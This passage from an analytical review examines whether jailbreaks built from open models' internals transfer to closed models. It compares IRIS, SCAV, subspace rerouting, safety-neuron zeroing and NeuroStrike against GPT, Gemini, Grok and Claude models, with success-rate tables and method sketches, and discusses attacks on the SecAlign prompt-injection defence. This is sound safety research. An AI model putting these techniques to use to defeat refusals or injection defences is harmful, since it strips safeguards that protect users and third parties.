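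Deleting a sentence changed the activations by a similar amount across models (0.843), but how closely that change pointed towards "yes" or "no" was not similar (0.201). A researcher who compared only attention patterns, or only the size of the changes, would conclude that the models work alike and miss the difference that affects their answers.

Two models from the same developer can also react differently to the same change. In a separate test on 400 questions about whether a statement follows from a passage, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the system prompt and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. Agreement between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was about 0.84 on the answers but never above 0.10 on the shifts. Many jailbreaks work by reframing a request, so one model's response to a new framing may not predict another's.

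Some explanations transferred much better than the averages suggest. On the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5 14B, the best open stand-in for GPT-4o, identified the sentence that most affected GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence with the most words in common gave 63%. On the remaining questions, Qwen's success rate fell to 47%. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident did not improve the rate.

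*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) proposes using small open models as cheap stand-ins when explaining expensive ones. A statistical check tests whether the two models respond alike to small changes in the input, and only small models that pass are used for explanations.

These experiments use ordinary questions and explain an answer by pointing to parts of the input. They don't test whether a closed model has a refusal direction, or whether a jailbreak suppresses that direction as it does in an open model. Chlenski and colleagues also had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose interfaces don't reveal the probabilities. An outsider could study refusals without the probabilities by deleting phrases from borderline requests, sending each version to each model many times, and comparing which deletions change the refusal rate. There appears to be no published comparison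 of this kind between open models and current closed ones.

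## Do attacks guided by a model's internals transfer better?

Researchers can also test an explanation of refusal by basing an attack on it. If a closed model refuses in roughly the same way as an open one, text that suppresses the open model's refusal direction should work on the closed model more often than text chosen without using the open model's internals. Huang and colleagues tested this fairly directly by adding suppression of the refusal direction to two existing search methods, running them on Llama 3, and sending the resulting text to OpenAI's models.

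### Adding the refusal direction to a search

GCG scores a candidate suffix only by how probable it makes a chosen reply. Huang and colleagues' method, IRIS, also penalises the candidate for any activation that remains along the refusal direction. In the earlier toy model, a harmful request had a component of 5 along that direction. Suppose one suffix makes the chosen reply quite probable but leaves the component at 4, while another makes the reply slightly less probable and cuts the component to 1. GCG ranks the first suffix higher, while IRIS will usually rank the second higher.

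The team combined IRIS with two searches, GCG and AutoDAN. AutoDAN starts from a hand-written jailbreak, generates variations on it and keeps those that score best. The team ran each search on Llama 3 8B Instruct once for each of 50 AdvBench requests, then tried the best of the 50 resulting suffixes on 50 unseen requests. Each target answered each request once, and the classifier Llama Guard 2 judged the answer. The table gives the success rate in per cent.

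| Search | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| GCG with IRIS | 22 | 22 | 30 | 86 |
| AutoDAN | 56 | 60 | 14 | 72 |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 76 | 86 | 52 | 90 |

IRIS raised the success rate in all eight comparisons, by between 18 and 66 points. The size of each gain is less certain than the overall pattern, because each rate comes from only 50 requests. AutoDAN's rise from 56% to 76% on GPT-4o is a difference of ten requests, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 38 points if the two results are treated as independent samples. For the rise from 14% to 52% on GPT-4, the interval is about 21 to 55 points. Neither interval accounts for chance in the search, and another 50 searches might produce a better or worse suffix.

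Huang and colleagues also don't make clear which model's answers they used to choose the best suffix. In their tests on open models, they define the best suffix separately for each pair of source and target, so they chose it by its success on the target. For the closed models, they write only that the best suffix came from the training requests. If they used the closed model's answers, they tuned the attack on its target, which would probably inflate the success rates in every row of the table. This matters more for the absolute rates than for the comparison between rows.

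Success rates fell when Huang and colleagues tried the AutoDAN and IRIS suffixes on 200 requests from *HarmBench*. Using the same judge, they measured 44% on GPT-4o, 58% on GPT-4o mini, 32% on GPT-4 and 83% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. AdvBench covers a narrow range of topics. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) reports that 46% of its requests concern cybersecurity. Huang and colleagues give no *HarmBench* results for plain GCG or AutoDAN on the closed models, so their evidence that IRIS improves transfer to these models comes from AdvBench alone.

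### Did suppressing refusal cause the gain?

IRIS both penalises the refusal direction and changes the target reply, but it separates the effects of these changes only on Llama 3, the source model. When each suffix was tested on the request it was optimised for, plain GCG succeeded 2% of the time. Adding the refusal penalty while keeping the stock reply raised this to 50%, and changing the reply as well raised it to 58%. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the improvement on the source model.

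The new reply in IRIS might help more with transfer to closed models than with success on Llama 3. It removes the fixed opening, and that change produced most of Yang and colleagues' gain in transfer.

A rival method called SCAV provides a useful second comparison because it doesn't aim for any particular reply. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, trained a linear classifier to tell harmful instructions from safe ones using a model's activations **a**:

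$$P(\text{harmful}) = \text{sigmoid}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If **w** is the toy model's unit vector (0.6, 0.8) and *b* is −2, a request with a component of 5 along **w** gets a probability of sigmoid(3), or 0.95. If a suffix cuts the component to 1, the probability falls to sigmoid(−1), or 0.27. The classifier was more than 95% accurate from about the tenth layer onwards in Vicuna and Llama 2, but much less accurate in Alpaca, a model without safety training.

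SCAV searches for text that lowers this probability while changing the activations as little as possible. This is close to suppressing the refusal direction. When Winninger and colleagues trained similar classifiers on small open models, **w** pointed in nearly the same direction as the refusal direction, and *b* was close to zero.

SCAV uses AutoDAN's search procedure, so comparing the two shows what the internal measure adds when no target reply is involved. Huang and colleagues ran the SCAV developers' code on Llama 3. SCAV reached 54% on GPT-4, compared with 14% for plain AutoDAN and 52% for AutoDAN with IRIS, so a large gain on GPT-4 doesn't require a new target reply. But SCAV improved on AutoDAN by only 4 points on GPT-4o and 10 on GPT-4o mini, and it made no difference on GPT-3.5 Turbo. IRIS did better on all three, but we can't tell from these results how much of that advantage came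 from the reply.

The paper is inconsistent about whether IRIS or SCAV is better on GPT-4. A paired statistical test in an appendix shows IRIS significantly ahead (*p* = 0.013), but in the main results IRIS is one request behind. Either the two results come from different data or one contains an error.

SCAV's most striking results come from editing the activations of open models directly, not from transfer to closed models. Xu and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.14% across seven open models with this method, counting an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases. Their closed target was an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and they claim in the abstract only that the text attacks "may be transferable" to GPT-4.

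### A typical suffix or the best of fifty

How much IRIS helps depends on how many suffixes the attacker can try. Each cell below gives the own-request, best-single-suffix and any-of-50 rates as percentages.

| Search | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| AutoDAN | 2 / 56 / 70 | 6 / 60 / 68 |
| SCAV | 6 / 60 / 92 | 4 / 70 / 92 |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 54 / 76 / 86 | 46 / 86 / 90 |

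IRIS has its largest advantage when nobody selects the best suffix. On GPT-4o, its suffixes worked on 54% of their own requests, compared with 2% for AutoDAN and 6% for SCAV. Most AutoDAN and SCAV suffixes failed, but a few worked on many requests, so picking the best of 50 narrows the gap considerably.

With 50 tries, SCAV overtook IRIS by three requests on GPT-4o and one on GPT-4o mini. SCAV also uses a model's internals, so this isn't evidence against using them, but it does suggest that the exact measure of refusal matters less to an attacker with many tries. Both methods still did much better than plain AutoDAN. The difference was larger on o3-mini, where SCAV reached 80% and IRIS 78%, against 38% for AutoDAN. None of these comparisons includes the requests without an attack, so the share that the closed models would have answered anyway is unknown.

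### The hand-written starting point

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoDAN with IRIS is partly human-made. On GPT-4o, switching from GCG to AutoDAN added 54 points with or without IRIS, while adding IRIS gained 20 points with either search. On GPT-4, IRIS made the larger difference, adding 30 points to GCG and 38 to AutoDAN, while switching from GCG to AutoDAN added 14 points without IRIS and 22 with it.

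IRIS, SCAV and plain AutoDAN all start from a hand-written jailbreak, so the starting text can't easily explain why the first two beat AutoDAN. But it does affect how to interpret the paper's headline figure of 76% on GPT-4o. The fully automatic version of IRIS, which builds on GCG, reached 22%, which is a better guide to what an attacker could gain from a model's internals without starting from a good jailbreak.

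The source model can matter as much as the method. Plain GCG suffixes found on Mistral v0.1 reached 92% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, slightly above the best IRIS result from Llama 3. The 92% is probably too high, because it appears to come from the same 50 requests that the team used to pick the best suffix. Plain GCG suffixes from Llama 3 reached 50% when measured the same way, but only 20% on unseen requests. On the harder targets, plain GCG reached at most 6% (GPT-4o) and 2% (GPT-4) from any source model, so changing the source can't replace IRIS there.

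### Stronger attacks or a shared mechanism?

IRIS may have transferred better because it found stronger jailbreaks, whether or not the closed models share Llama 3's refusal mechanism. It also made GCG far stronger on Llama 3 itself, and in Angell and colleagues' data, strong jailbreaks often transferred even between dissimilar models. Any method that improved the search as much might have transferred equally well. Yang and colleagues had already improved transfer without using activations.

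Huang and colleagues checked that successful suffixes suppress refusal. With these suffixes added, the cosine similarity between harmful requests and the refusal direction fell almost to the level of harmless requests. But the search was designed to produce this effect, and the team didn't compare it between source and target models. IRIS suffixes from Llama 3 worked on 82% of the requests they were optimized for on Vicuna and 90% on two versions of Mistral. These targets are open, so researchers could measure whether the refusal component falls in them too. They could also compare IRIS and GCG suffixes that are equally strong on Llama 3. If the IRIS suffixes still transferred better, strength on Llama 3 alone could not explain the difference.

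The distinction determines whether researchers can learn anything from a successful attack about how the closed model works internally. It hardly matters to an attacker, because the success rate is the same either way.

### The version with a sparse autoencoder

Huang and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder in place of the refusal direction. They looked for features that were active on harmful requests but not on successful jailbreaks or related contrast requests, and penalised suffixes that left those features active. They describe this version as consistently weaker in the main text, but the appendix results are more mixed.

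On Llama 3, the source model, the autoencoder version succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 50% for the refusal direction. On Llama 2, the only target, the autoencoder version did better, with 20% against 8%. A third version, which used the autoencoder's features to strengthen the refusal direction, succeeded 30% of the time on Llama 3 and 32% on Llama 2. If each rate comes from 50 requests, as elsewhere in the paper, the difference between 8% and 20% is only six requests and could easily be chance, while the difference between 8% and 32% is twelve requests and less likely to be.

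Both autoencoder versions were weaker on the source but stronger on the target, which suggests that transfer depends on more than an attack's strength on the source. The features may describe refusal in a way that the two Llama models share, while the refusal direction may include more that is specific to Llama 3. This explanation is tentative because the evidence comes from one pair of open models from the same developer, with no closed target. Still, the results are a reason not to dismiss autoencoders for transfer just because they did worse on the source.

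### High success on open models, poor transfer between them

Winninger and colleagues took the use of internals further by dropping the target reply. Their method, subspace rerouting, searches for text that moves a request's activations into the region where those of harmless requests normally fall. One version defines this region with linear classifiers and another with the refusal direction. A third targets the attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) involved in refusal.

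The classifier version succeeded on most requests to small open models: 91% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 88% for Llama 3.2 1B, 80% for Llama 3.2 3B and 84% for Gemma 2 2B. An improved version of GCG scored 85%, 6%, 0% and 53% on the same models. Rerouting was also much faster, taking about 20 seconds on average for an attack on Llama 3.2 1B, while a single GCG attempt took about an hour and a half.

Yet the team describes its transfer rates as "extremely poor". Six of the 12 source-target pairs among the four models had no successes. The highest rate was 33%, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen, which already answered 12% of the harmful requests with no attack. The next highest was 16%, between the two Llama models. Winninger and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the attack's precision. They tested no closed models, and they don't report how well GCG suffixes transferred between the same pairs. The experiment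 shows that strong guidance from internals doesn't guarantee transfer, but it doesn't show that such guidance makes transfer worse.

Optimizing the internal measure too closely may be part of the problem. In one run on Llama 3.2 1B, 92 of 160 candidates jailbroke the model, but the candidate with the lowest loss failed. If choosing the lowest loss can fail even on the source model, it is unlikely to find the text that works best on other models.

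A more recent study, Akar's bachelor's thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (ETH Zürich, August 2026), also found weak transfer. Akar looked for suffixes that reproduce the activations a steering vector would have caused. One vector made the model answer in German, and the other suppressed refusal. For each, Akar built a single suffix to work on about 20 training requests, then tried it on unseen requests and on related models. The refusal columns cover two selections of harmful requests, and *HarmBench*'s classifier judged the answers. All figures are success rates in per cent, and the rates on other models use the training requests.

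| Source model and test | German | Refusal, first set | Refusal, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, training requests | 90.0 | 45.5 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, unseen requests | 73.3 | 31.8 | 30.0 |
| to Gemma 1.1 2B | 65.0 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| to Gemma 2 9B | 5.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, training requests | 95.0 | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, unseen requests | 80.0 | 59.1 | 45.0 |
| to Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 95.0 | 31.8 | 40.0 |
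| to Qwen3 4B | 60.0 | 9.1 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, training requests | 95.0 | 36.4 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unseen requests | 96.7 | 36.4 | 60.0 |
| to Llama 3.2 1B | 95.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |

The refusal suffix from Gemma 2 2B worked on 10 of its 22 training requests (45.5%), but on none of them when Akar sent them to Gemma 2 9B. With so few requests, the true rate on the larger model could still be as high as about 13%, and the suffix did work there on two of the 20 requests (10%) in the second set. Without any attack, Akar's source models answered between 4.5% and 13.6% of the first set, so several of the transfer rates may have nothing to do with the suffix. Only the Qwen suffixes transferred at clearly higher rates, and mostly to an older model of similar size.

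The German suffixes transferred much better, so matching activations can produce text that works on other models. The exception was again Gemma 2 9B, at 5%. Akar then had another language model rewrite the suffix as readable text halfway through the search. On 30 unseen requests, the rewritten German suffix worked on Gemma 2 9B every time, while the rewritten refusal suffixes still worked only 0% to 10% of the time. Akar suggests that "answer in German" is easier to express in coherent words than an instruction that suppresses refusal. If so, the rewritten German suffix may transfer because it has become an ordinary instruction, which any capable model can follow regardless of its internals.

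In this study, guidance from internals did not clearly improve on GCG even on the source model. With a separate suffix for each request, Akar's method succeeded on 27.3% of requests on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 13.6% for GCG, but on Qwen3 1.7B it succeeded on 40.9%, compared with 50.0% for GCG. Adding the steering vector directly to Gemma's activations produced harmful answers to at most half of the requests, so even a suffix that imitated the vector perfectly would have had limited success. The thesis doesn't report how well GCG suffixes transferred, so the two methods can't be compared on transfer, as was also the case in the subspace rerouting experiments.

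Akar also casts doubt on the high success rates for subspace rerouting. When he judged Winninger and colleagues' published outputs with his own classifier, the rates were substantially lower, and he attributes the difference to the choice of judge. When he ran the refusal-direction version on Gemma 2 2B himself, none of the answers contained refusal phrases, but the classifier counted only 4.5% of them as harmful. Winninger and colleagues had reported 54% for that version and model.

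The poor results between small open models don't contradict the gains on OpenAI's models. IRIS suffixes transferred badly to one open target too, succeeding on only 8% of requests to Llama 2. The methods also differ in ways that could affect transfer. Of the four, only IRIS still rewards a suffix for making a particular reply more probable. SCAV nevertheless transferred well to GPT-4, perhaps because it starts from readable text. None of the four studies varied these features one at a time on the same targets.

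### Which closed models the results cover

All the closed models in these studies came from OpenAI. None is newer than o3-mini, released in January 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced them all. Huang and colleagues also tested o1-preview and o1-mini, where the best single suffix from AutoDAN with IRIS reached 48% and 54% respectively. They tested two DeepSeek models through DeepSeek's interface, but no Claude or Gemini model. A separate attack guided by individual neurons has targeted Gemini, and it bears on whether attacks transfer better between models from the same developer.

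The best suffix's success rate also overstates how often a typical attempt succeeds. Of 2,500 attempts on o1-mini, OpenAI's filter blocked 1,023, the model refused 939 and 538 succeeded. The average success rate was therefore 21.5%, or 36.4% among attempts that reached the model.

The later studies by Winninger and colleagues and by Akar didn't repeat the IRIS test on closed models. Hofer and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their transferred strings came from GCG without a refusal term. Those strings succeeded less than 2% of the time. Plain GCG also succeeded only 2% of the time on GPT-4o, where adding IRIS raised the rate to 22%, so the low rates on the newer models don't show that strings built to suppress refusal would fail on them too.

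## Does a shared developer, base model or teacher make transfer easier?

An attacker who wants to jailbreak a closed Gemini model might start from Gemma, an open relative from the same developer, hoping that the two refuse in similar ways. Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues tested this most directly in *NeuroStrike* (2026). They trained a model to write jailbreaks for Gemma 3, using information from Gemma's internals, and sent the prompts to three Gemini models. About half of the attempts succeeded. However, prompts developed on Gemma also worked 43.8% of the time on xAI's closed Grok 3 beta, which has no known relation to Gemma, so the Gemini result is weaker evidence than it first appears that attacks transfer more easily between related models.

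### Safety neurons

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. A neuron is a single number computed inside this block, whereas the refusal direction can combine thousands of numbers.

To find the neurons most involved in recognising harmful requests, Wu and colleagues recorded activations on more than 7,000 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts. They trained linear classifiers to tell the two apart, much as SCAV does, and classed a neuron as a safety neuron if its weight in the classifier was unusually large and positive.

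Suppose a layer has four neurons, with classifier weights of 0.1, 2, −0.1 and 0. A harmful request produces the activations 1, 3, 2 and 1, so its score is 0.1 + 6 − 0.2 + 0 = 5.9, and nearly all of that comes from the second neuron. If a researcher sets that neuron to zero, the score falls to −0.1 and the classifier no longer marks the request as harmful. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the team selected fewer than 1% of them.

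When they set these neurons to zero in 11 open models, the average attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from 12.1% to 76.9%. The rates afterwards ranged from 41.2% for the first-generation Gemma 2B to 89.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Average accuracy on six language and reasoning tests changed by between +0.3 and −6.4 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues saw smaller losses on most tests when they removed the refusal direction, though they used different models. The main results don't include a comparison with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much of the effect comes from general damage.

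### Reusing neurons on a model's relatives

Wu and colleagues also tested whether switching off safety neurons found in one model would disable refusal in related models. Eleven of these were versions fine-tuned for a particular use, such as medicine, finance, role play or Japanese. On average, they answered 25.1% of harmful requests before the neurons found in their parent models were switched off, and 78.5% afterwards. The parent models averaged about 76.7% with the same neurons off.

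Individual models varied widely around these averages. Google's Japanese version of Gemma 2 2B went from answering 0% of harmful requests to answering 63.9%. A role-play version of Qwen 2.5 14B rose only from 78.9% to 88.1%, because it had little refusal left to remove.

Five more relatives came from DeepSeek, which had trained existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its larger R1 model. Their average rate rose from 41.5% to 84.7%. Wu and colleagues give the second average as 77.7%, but the five figures in their table average 84.7%. For two of these models, they also report results using safety neurons found in the model itself. Neurons found in a related model worked about as well. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 83.1% with the related model's neurons and 81.5% with the model's own. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 86.9% with either set.

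DeepSeek made these five models by distilling R1, but the experiment doesn't test whether a shared teacher helps, because the neurons came from Qwen and Llama models that share a base with the distilled ones, not from R1. When two models descend from the same weights, a neuron at a given position can keep much the same role in both. There is no reason to expect this in independently trained models, just as a refusal direction from one model means nothing in another without translation.

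The results are therefore good evidence that a shared base model helps an attacker who can edit the target. They don't show that text transfers more easily between models that share a base, and an outsider can send only text to a closed model.

### From Gemma to Gemini

For the Gemini models, Wu and colleagues could use the safety neurons only to improve the text of their prompts. They trained a copy of Gemma 3 1B to turn plain requests into jailbreaks, first by imitating published examples and then by trial and error. A prompt earned a full reward if it jailbroke the source model, another copy of Gemma 3 1B. Failed prompts earned a partial reward, so the prompt writer could learn from them too. This reward was higher when the safety neurons behaved more as they do during successful jailbreaks.

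*NeuroStrike* tested the finished prompts on Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The preprint appeared in September 2025, and all three models are now out of date. For comparison, the paper also tested plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and three automated methods that query the target: PAIR, TAP and Puzzler, which builds indirect, game-like prompts. The table gives success rates in per cent.

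| Target | Plain request | Written by people | Wu and colleagues | PAIR | TAP | Puzzler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.8 | 15.7 | 54.7 | 37.3 | 14.0 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.0 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.4 | 5.3 | 55.7 | 54.9 | 32.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 10.6 | 24.6 | 79.9 | 33.9 | 20.4 | 94.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 3.6 | 6.3 | 78.9 | 18.9 | 12.2 | 97.2 |
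| Grok 3 beta | 2.5 | 2.5 | 43.8 | – | – | – |

Wu and colleagues report an average of 63.7% across "five black-box models", excluding Grok. But two of the five are open models that the team treated as closed, and one of those, Gemma 3 1B, is also the source model. The average for the three Gemini models alone is 53.2%.

The scoring may also favour the team's own prompts. The classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the answers in the final test and also helped decide which prompts earned a reward during training. The prompt writer could therefore have learned to draw out answers that Llama Guard wrongly marks as harmful, an advantage the human-written jailbreaks didn't have. Using a different judge, or having people read a sample of the answers, would show how much this matters.

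### Kinship or strong prompts?

Grok, made by a different developer, provides the best available check on whether the shared developer explains the prompts' success on Gemini. The prompts succeeded 43.8% of the time on Grok, 9.4 percentage points below the Gemini average. If the shared developer were the main reason, the rate on Grok should have been much lower.

The gap may have nothing to do with Gemini's relationship to Gemma, because some models are easier to jailbreak than others. The team's Gemma-based prompts beat human-written jailbreaks by an average of 41.0 points on the Gemini models and 41.3 on Grok. They beat plain requests by 52.1 points on Gemini and 41.3 on Grok. So Gemini appears more vulnerable than Grok to these prompts only when the baseline is plain requests.

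To separate kinship from a target's general vulnerability, researchers need a related and an unrelated source, and they need to test both on a related and an unrelated target. If *s* is the success rate, the effect of kinship is

$$(s_{\text{Gemma}\to\text{Gemini}}-s_{\text{Qwen}\to\text{Gemini}})-(s_{\text{Gemma}\to\text{Grok}}-s_{\text{Qwen}\to\text{Grok}})$$

Wu and colleagues found that prompts built on Gemma succeeded about 53% of the time on Gemini and 44% on Grok. Suppose prompts built on Qwen had succeeded 49% of the time on Gemini and 40% on Grok. Gemma's prompts would then be 4 points better on both targets, and the effect of Gemma's kinship with Gemini would be zero. If Qwen's prompts had instead succeeded 29% of the time on Gemini and 40% on Grok, Gemma's lead would be 24 points on Gemini and 4 on Grok, and the effect would be 24 − 4 = 20 points.

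The team had already trained a Qwen-based prompt writer against Qwen 2.5 32B to attack QwQ 32B. They report no results for its prompts on Gemini or Grok.

QwQ 32B offers a stronger case that transfer is easier between related models, because the team describes Qwen 2.5 32B as its base model. Prompts built on Qwen 2.5 succeeded against QwQ 78.9% of the time, compared with 6.3% for human-written jailbreaks. The gain was much larger than on any Gemini model, but the model used to write the prompts was also about 32 times the size of the one used for Gemini. Without a comparison to an unrelated source model of similar size, we can't tell whether the larger gain came from the shared base model or the size of the source model.

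### How much the neurons contributed

The contribution of the neuron signal is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues tested three versions of the prompt writer on Gemma 3 1B, the source model. The version trained only on published jailbreaks succeeded 53.6% of the time. Rewarding successful prompts raised the rate to 65.3%, and adding the neuron signal raised it another 7.9 points, to 73.2%. Imitating existing jailbreaks therefore accounted for most of the success on this model.

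Even those 7.9 points are uncertain, because the complete method scored 73.2% on Gemma in this comparison but 79.9% on the same model in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the 6.7-point difference. The team might have tested different prompts each time. The method calls for sending only prompts that have already worked on the source model, but it isn't clear whether both tests did this.

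The team didn't repeat the comparison on Gemini, so the neurons could have added more than 7.9 points there, or nothing. They might help if Gemma and Gemini recognise harmful requests in similar ways, but they could also steer the prompt writer towards quirks of Gemma. That seems to have happened in Winninger and colleagues' experiments, where attacks guided by the source model's internals worked very well on that model and poorly on others.

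Puzzler averaged 85.1% on the same five models without using any model internals (the paper reports 85.7%, but its own figures average 85.1%). On the three Gemini models it averaged 78.0%, about 25 points more than the Gemma-based prompts. But Puzzler adapts its prompts by interacting with the target, while Wu and colleagues developed theirs offline, which gives a provider fewer failed attempts to notice. An attacker willing to risk being noticed would have done better on these models with Puzzler, which needs no open-weight relative.

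### Which closed models come from open ones?

Wu and colleagues argue that suitable open-weight relatives of a closed model are easy to find because many commercial models are derived from open ones. Their examples are "Mistral variants in Claude, Gemma in Gemini, LLaMA in Meta AI".

The paper cites no source for its claim that Claude contains Mistral models, so the claim is not a reason to choose a Mistral model for attacking Claude. Its claim about Gemini reverses the relationship that Google describes in the first Gemma report, which the paper cites. Its claim about Meta AI is more plausible because Meta develops both the assistant and the Llama models, but that claim has no citation either.

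If Google had fine-tuned Gemini from Gemma, the two would share weights, and the results on fine-tuned relatives would be directly relevant. Shared research could mean much less, such as similar network designs or training methods. The attack also relies on safety neurons having similar activations in the open and closed models. Only Google can check this for Gemini, and the success of the prompts doesn't establish it, since they also worked on Grok.

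### Vicuna and ChatGPT

The idea that a shared teacher helps transfer goes back to the first GCG experiments. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. They likened Vicuna to a distilled copy of GPT-3.5 and noted that, in image recognition, attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models.

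Their results also include evidence against this explanation. The better of the two Vicuna suffixes did almost as well on Google's PaLM-2 as on GPT-3.5, although PaLM-2 had more chances to produce a harmful answer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo was also very vulnerable to plain GCG suffixes from Mistral v0.1, a model from another developer. This second comparison is imperfect because public training sets of the time often included ChatGPT's answers, and Mistral's model may have learned from some of them.

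*TAO-Attack*'s Vicuna suffix had a high success rate on only one of its four closed targets, GPT-3.5 Turbo. This fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, since GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been the easiest of the four to attack.

Zou and colleagues proposed a better test, distilling open models from Claude, GPT-4 and other closed models to see whether attacks on each student transfer better to its own teacher. They took a step towards this by building a suffix on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's answers. That suffix had the highest average success rate across a group of closed models, but the average can't show whether it worked especially well on Claude, as the conjecture predicts. A suffix that works better on every model would suggest that its source model is better for building attacks in general, regardless of its teacher.

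Angell and colleagues came closer to the proposed test in their imitation experiments, but they used only open models and didn't check whether the attacks also worked better against unrelated targets.

### Transfer within the Llama family

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest contrast between related and unrelated sources. It tests SecAlign, a training method that teaches models to ignore instructions hidden in the material they process.

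The Checkpoint-GCG attack exploits the fact that a model becomes resistant gradually during this training. It finds a suffix that works on an early saved version of the model, then uses that suffix to start the search on the next version. By the final version, the search starts much closer to a working suffix than ordinary GCG does. Outsiders don't have the saved versions of someone else's model, but they can train a similar model themselves and attack that.

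Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues built one suffix on a version of Llama 3 8B defended with SecAlign and tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model based on Llama 3.1 8B with an improved version of the defence. The suffix succeeded 75.3% of the time on unseen inputs to the source model and 63.9% of the time on the target (95% interval 57.2% to 70.2%). Suffixes from Mistral and Qwen models succeeded 0% of the time.

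These figures don't depend on an AI judge, because the hidden instruction told the model to print a particular word and software could check whether it did. Printing that word is harmless, though, so the study doesn't measure how easily a suffix can overcome a model's refusal of a dangerous request.

The team had also applied SecAlign to the study's Mistral and Qwen models. If those defended versions were the sources in the transfer test, a similar defence wasn't enough for transfer, and something else that Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 share must have helped. It could be similar internal representations, similar training data or the tokenizer. Llama 3 and 3.1 use the same tokenizer, while the Mistral and Qwen models use others. A GCG suffix is a precise sequence of tokens, so a model that splits the same characters differently receives a different sequence.

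The source models also differed in size. The Qwen model had 1.5 billion parameters, while the Llama models had 8 billion each, and a suffix from a weaker source model might transfer poorly to any target.

Ordinary GCG suffixes from the same defended Llama 3 model also transferred 0% of the time. They had failed on unseen inputs to the source model too, so this isn't evidence against the idea that attacks transfer more easily between related models.

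Hofer and colleagues' GCG strings also transferred within the Qwen3 family but rarely to closed models from other developers. The related targets in both studies were open models. There is therefore fairly good evidence that nonsense strings transfer better within a family of open models, but this is untested for closed models, which may share much less with their open relatives.

### Large differences between one developer's models

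*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) provides evidence that a shared developer is not enough to make attacks usually transfer between models. They combined a hand-written prompt with a suffix found on GPT-4 and tried it on six of Anthropic's models, all since replaced. The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests for which the attack succeeded on each model.

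| Target | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96 |

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus together in one model family, but the attack always succeeded on one and never on the other. The attack came from an OpenAI model, so nearly perfect transfer didn't require a shared developer. The success rates are high partly because the team tried the attack several times on each request and counted the request as a success if any attempt worked.

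Opus resisted the transferred prompt but not every attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a feature of Anthropic's interface that let them write the beginning of the model's reply, and reported 100% success on all six models, including Opus, although their judge made several mistakes on Claude 2.1. A single failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models refuse through different mechanisms.

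OpenAI's models also differed. The team's standard hand-written prompt, with no suffix, succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 28% to GPT-4 Turbo and 0% to GPT-4o. A prompt rewritten for GPT-4o succeeded 72% of the time against that model. Among the Gemini models that Wu and colleagues tested, PAIR's success rate ranged from 9.8% to 54.9%. A model's developer is evidently a poor guide to how it will respond to a particular attack.

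*JailBound* (2026) also found substantial transfer without a common developer. It reports average transfer rates of 36.3% to GPT-4o, 29.5% to GPT-4.1 and 32.9% to GPT-5.1 for prompts developed on Qwen 2.5 14B. The GPT-5.1 rate is far above the rates for nonsense strings on GPT-5, though the attacks and the ways of counting success differ. The prompts tuned most aggressively to the Qwen model transferred to GPT-5.1 at a rate of 25.5%, compared with 40.3% for the study's other set, which may be another case of overfitting to the source model.

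Qwen3.5 9B, a later model from the same developer as the source, was among the most vulnerable targets in *JailBound*. This fits the idea that a shared developer makes transfer easier, but so were OpenChat 3.6 8B and several Vicuna models, which are not Qwen models. Open-weight models were not always more vulnerable than closed ones either. The 11B version of Llama 3.2 had a transfer rate of 24.0%, lower than any of the three OpenAI models. The study didn't isolate the causes of these differences.

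### Testing open and closed siblings

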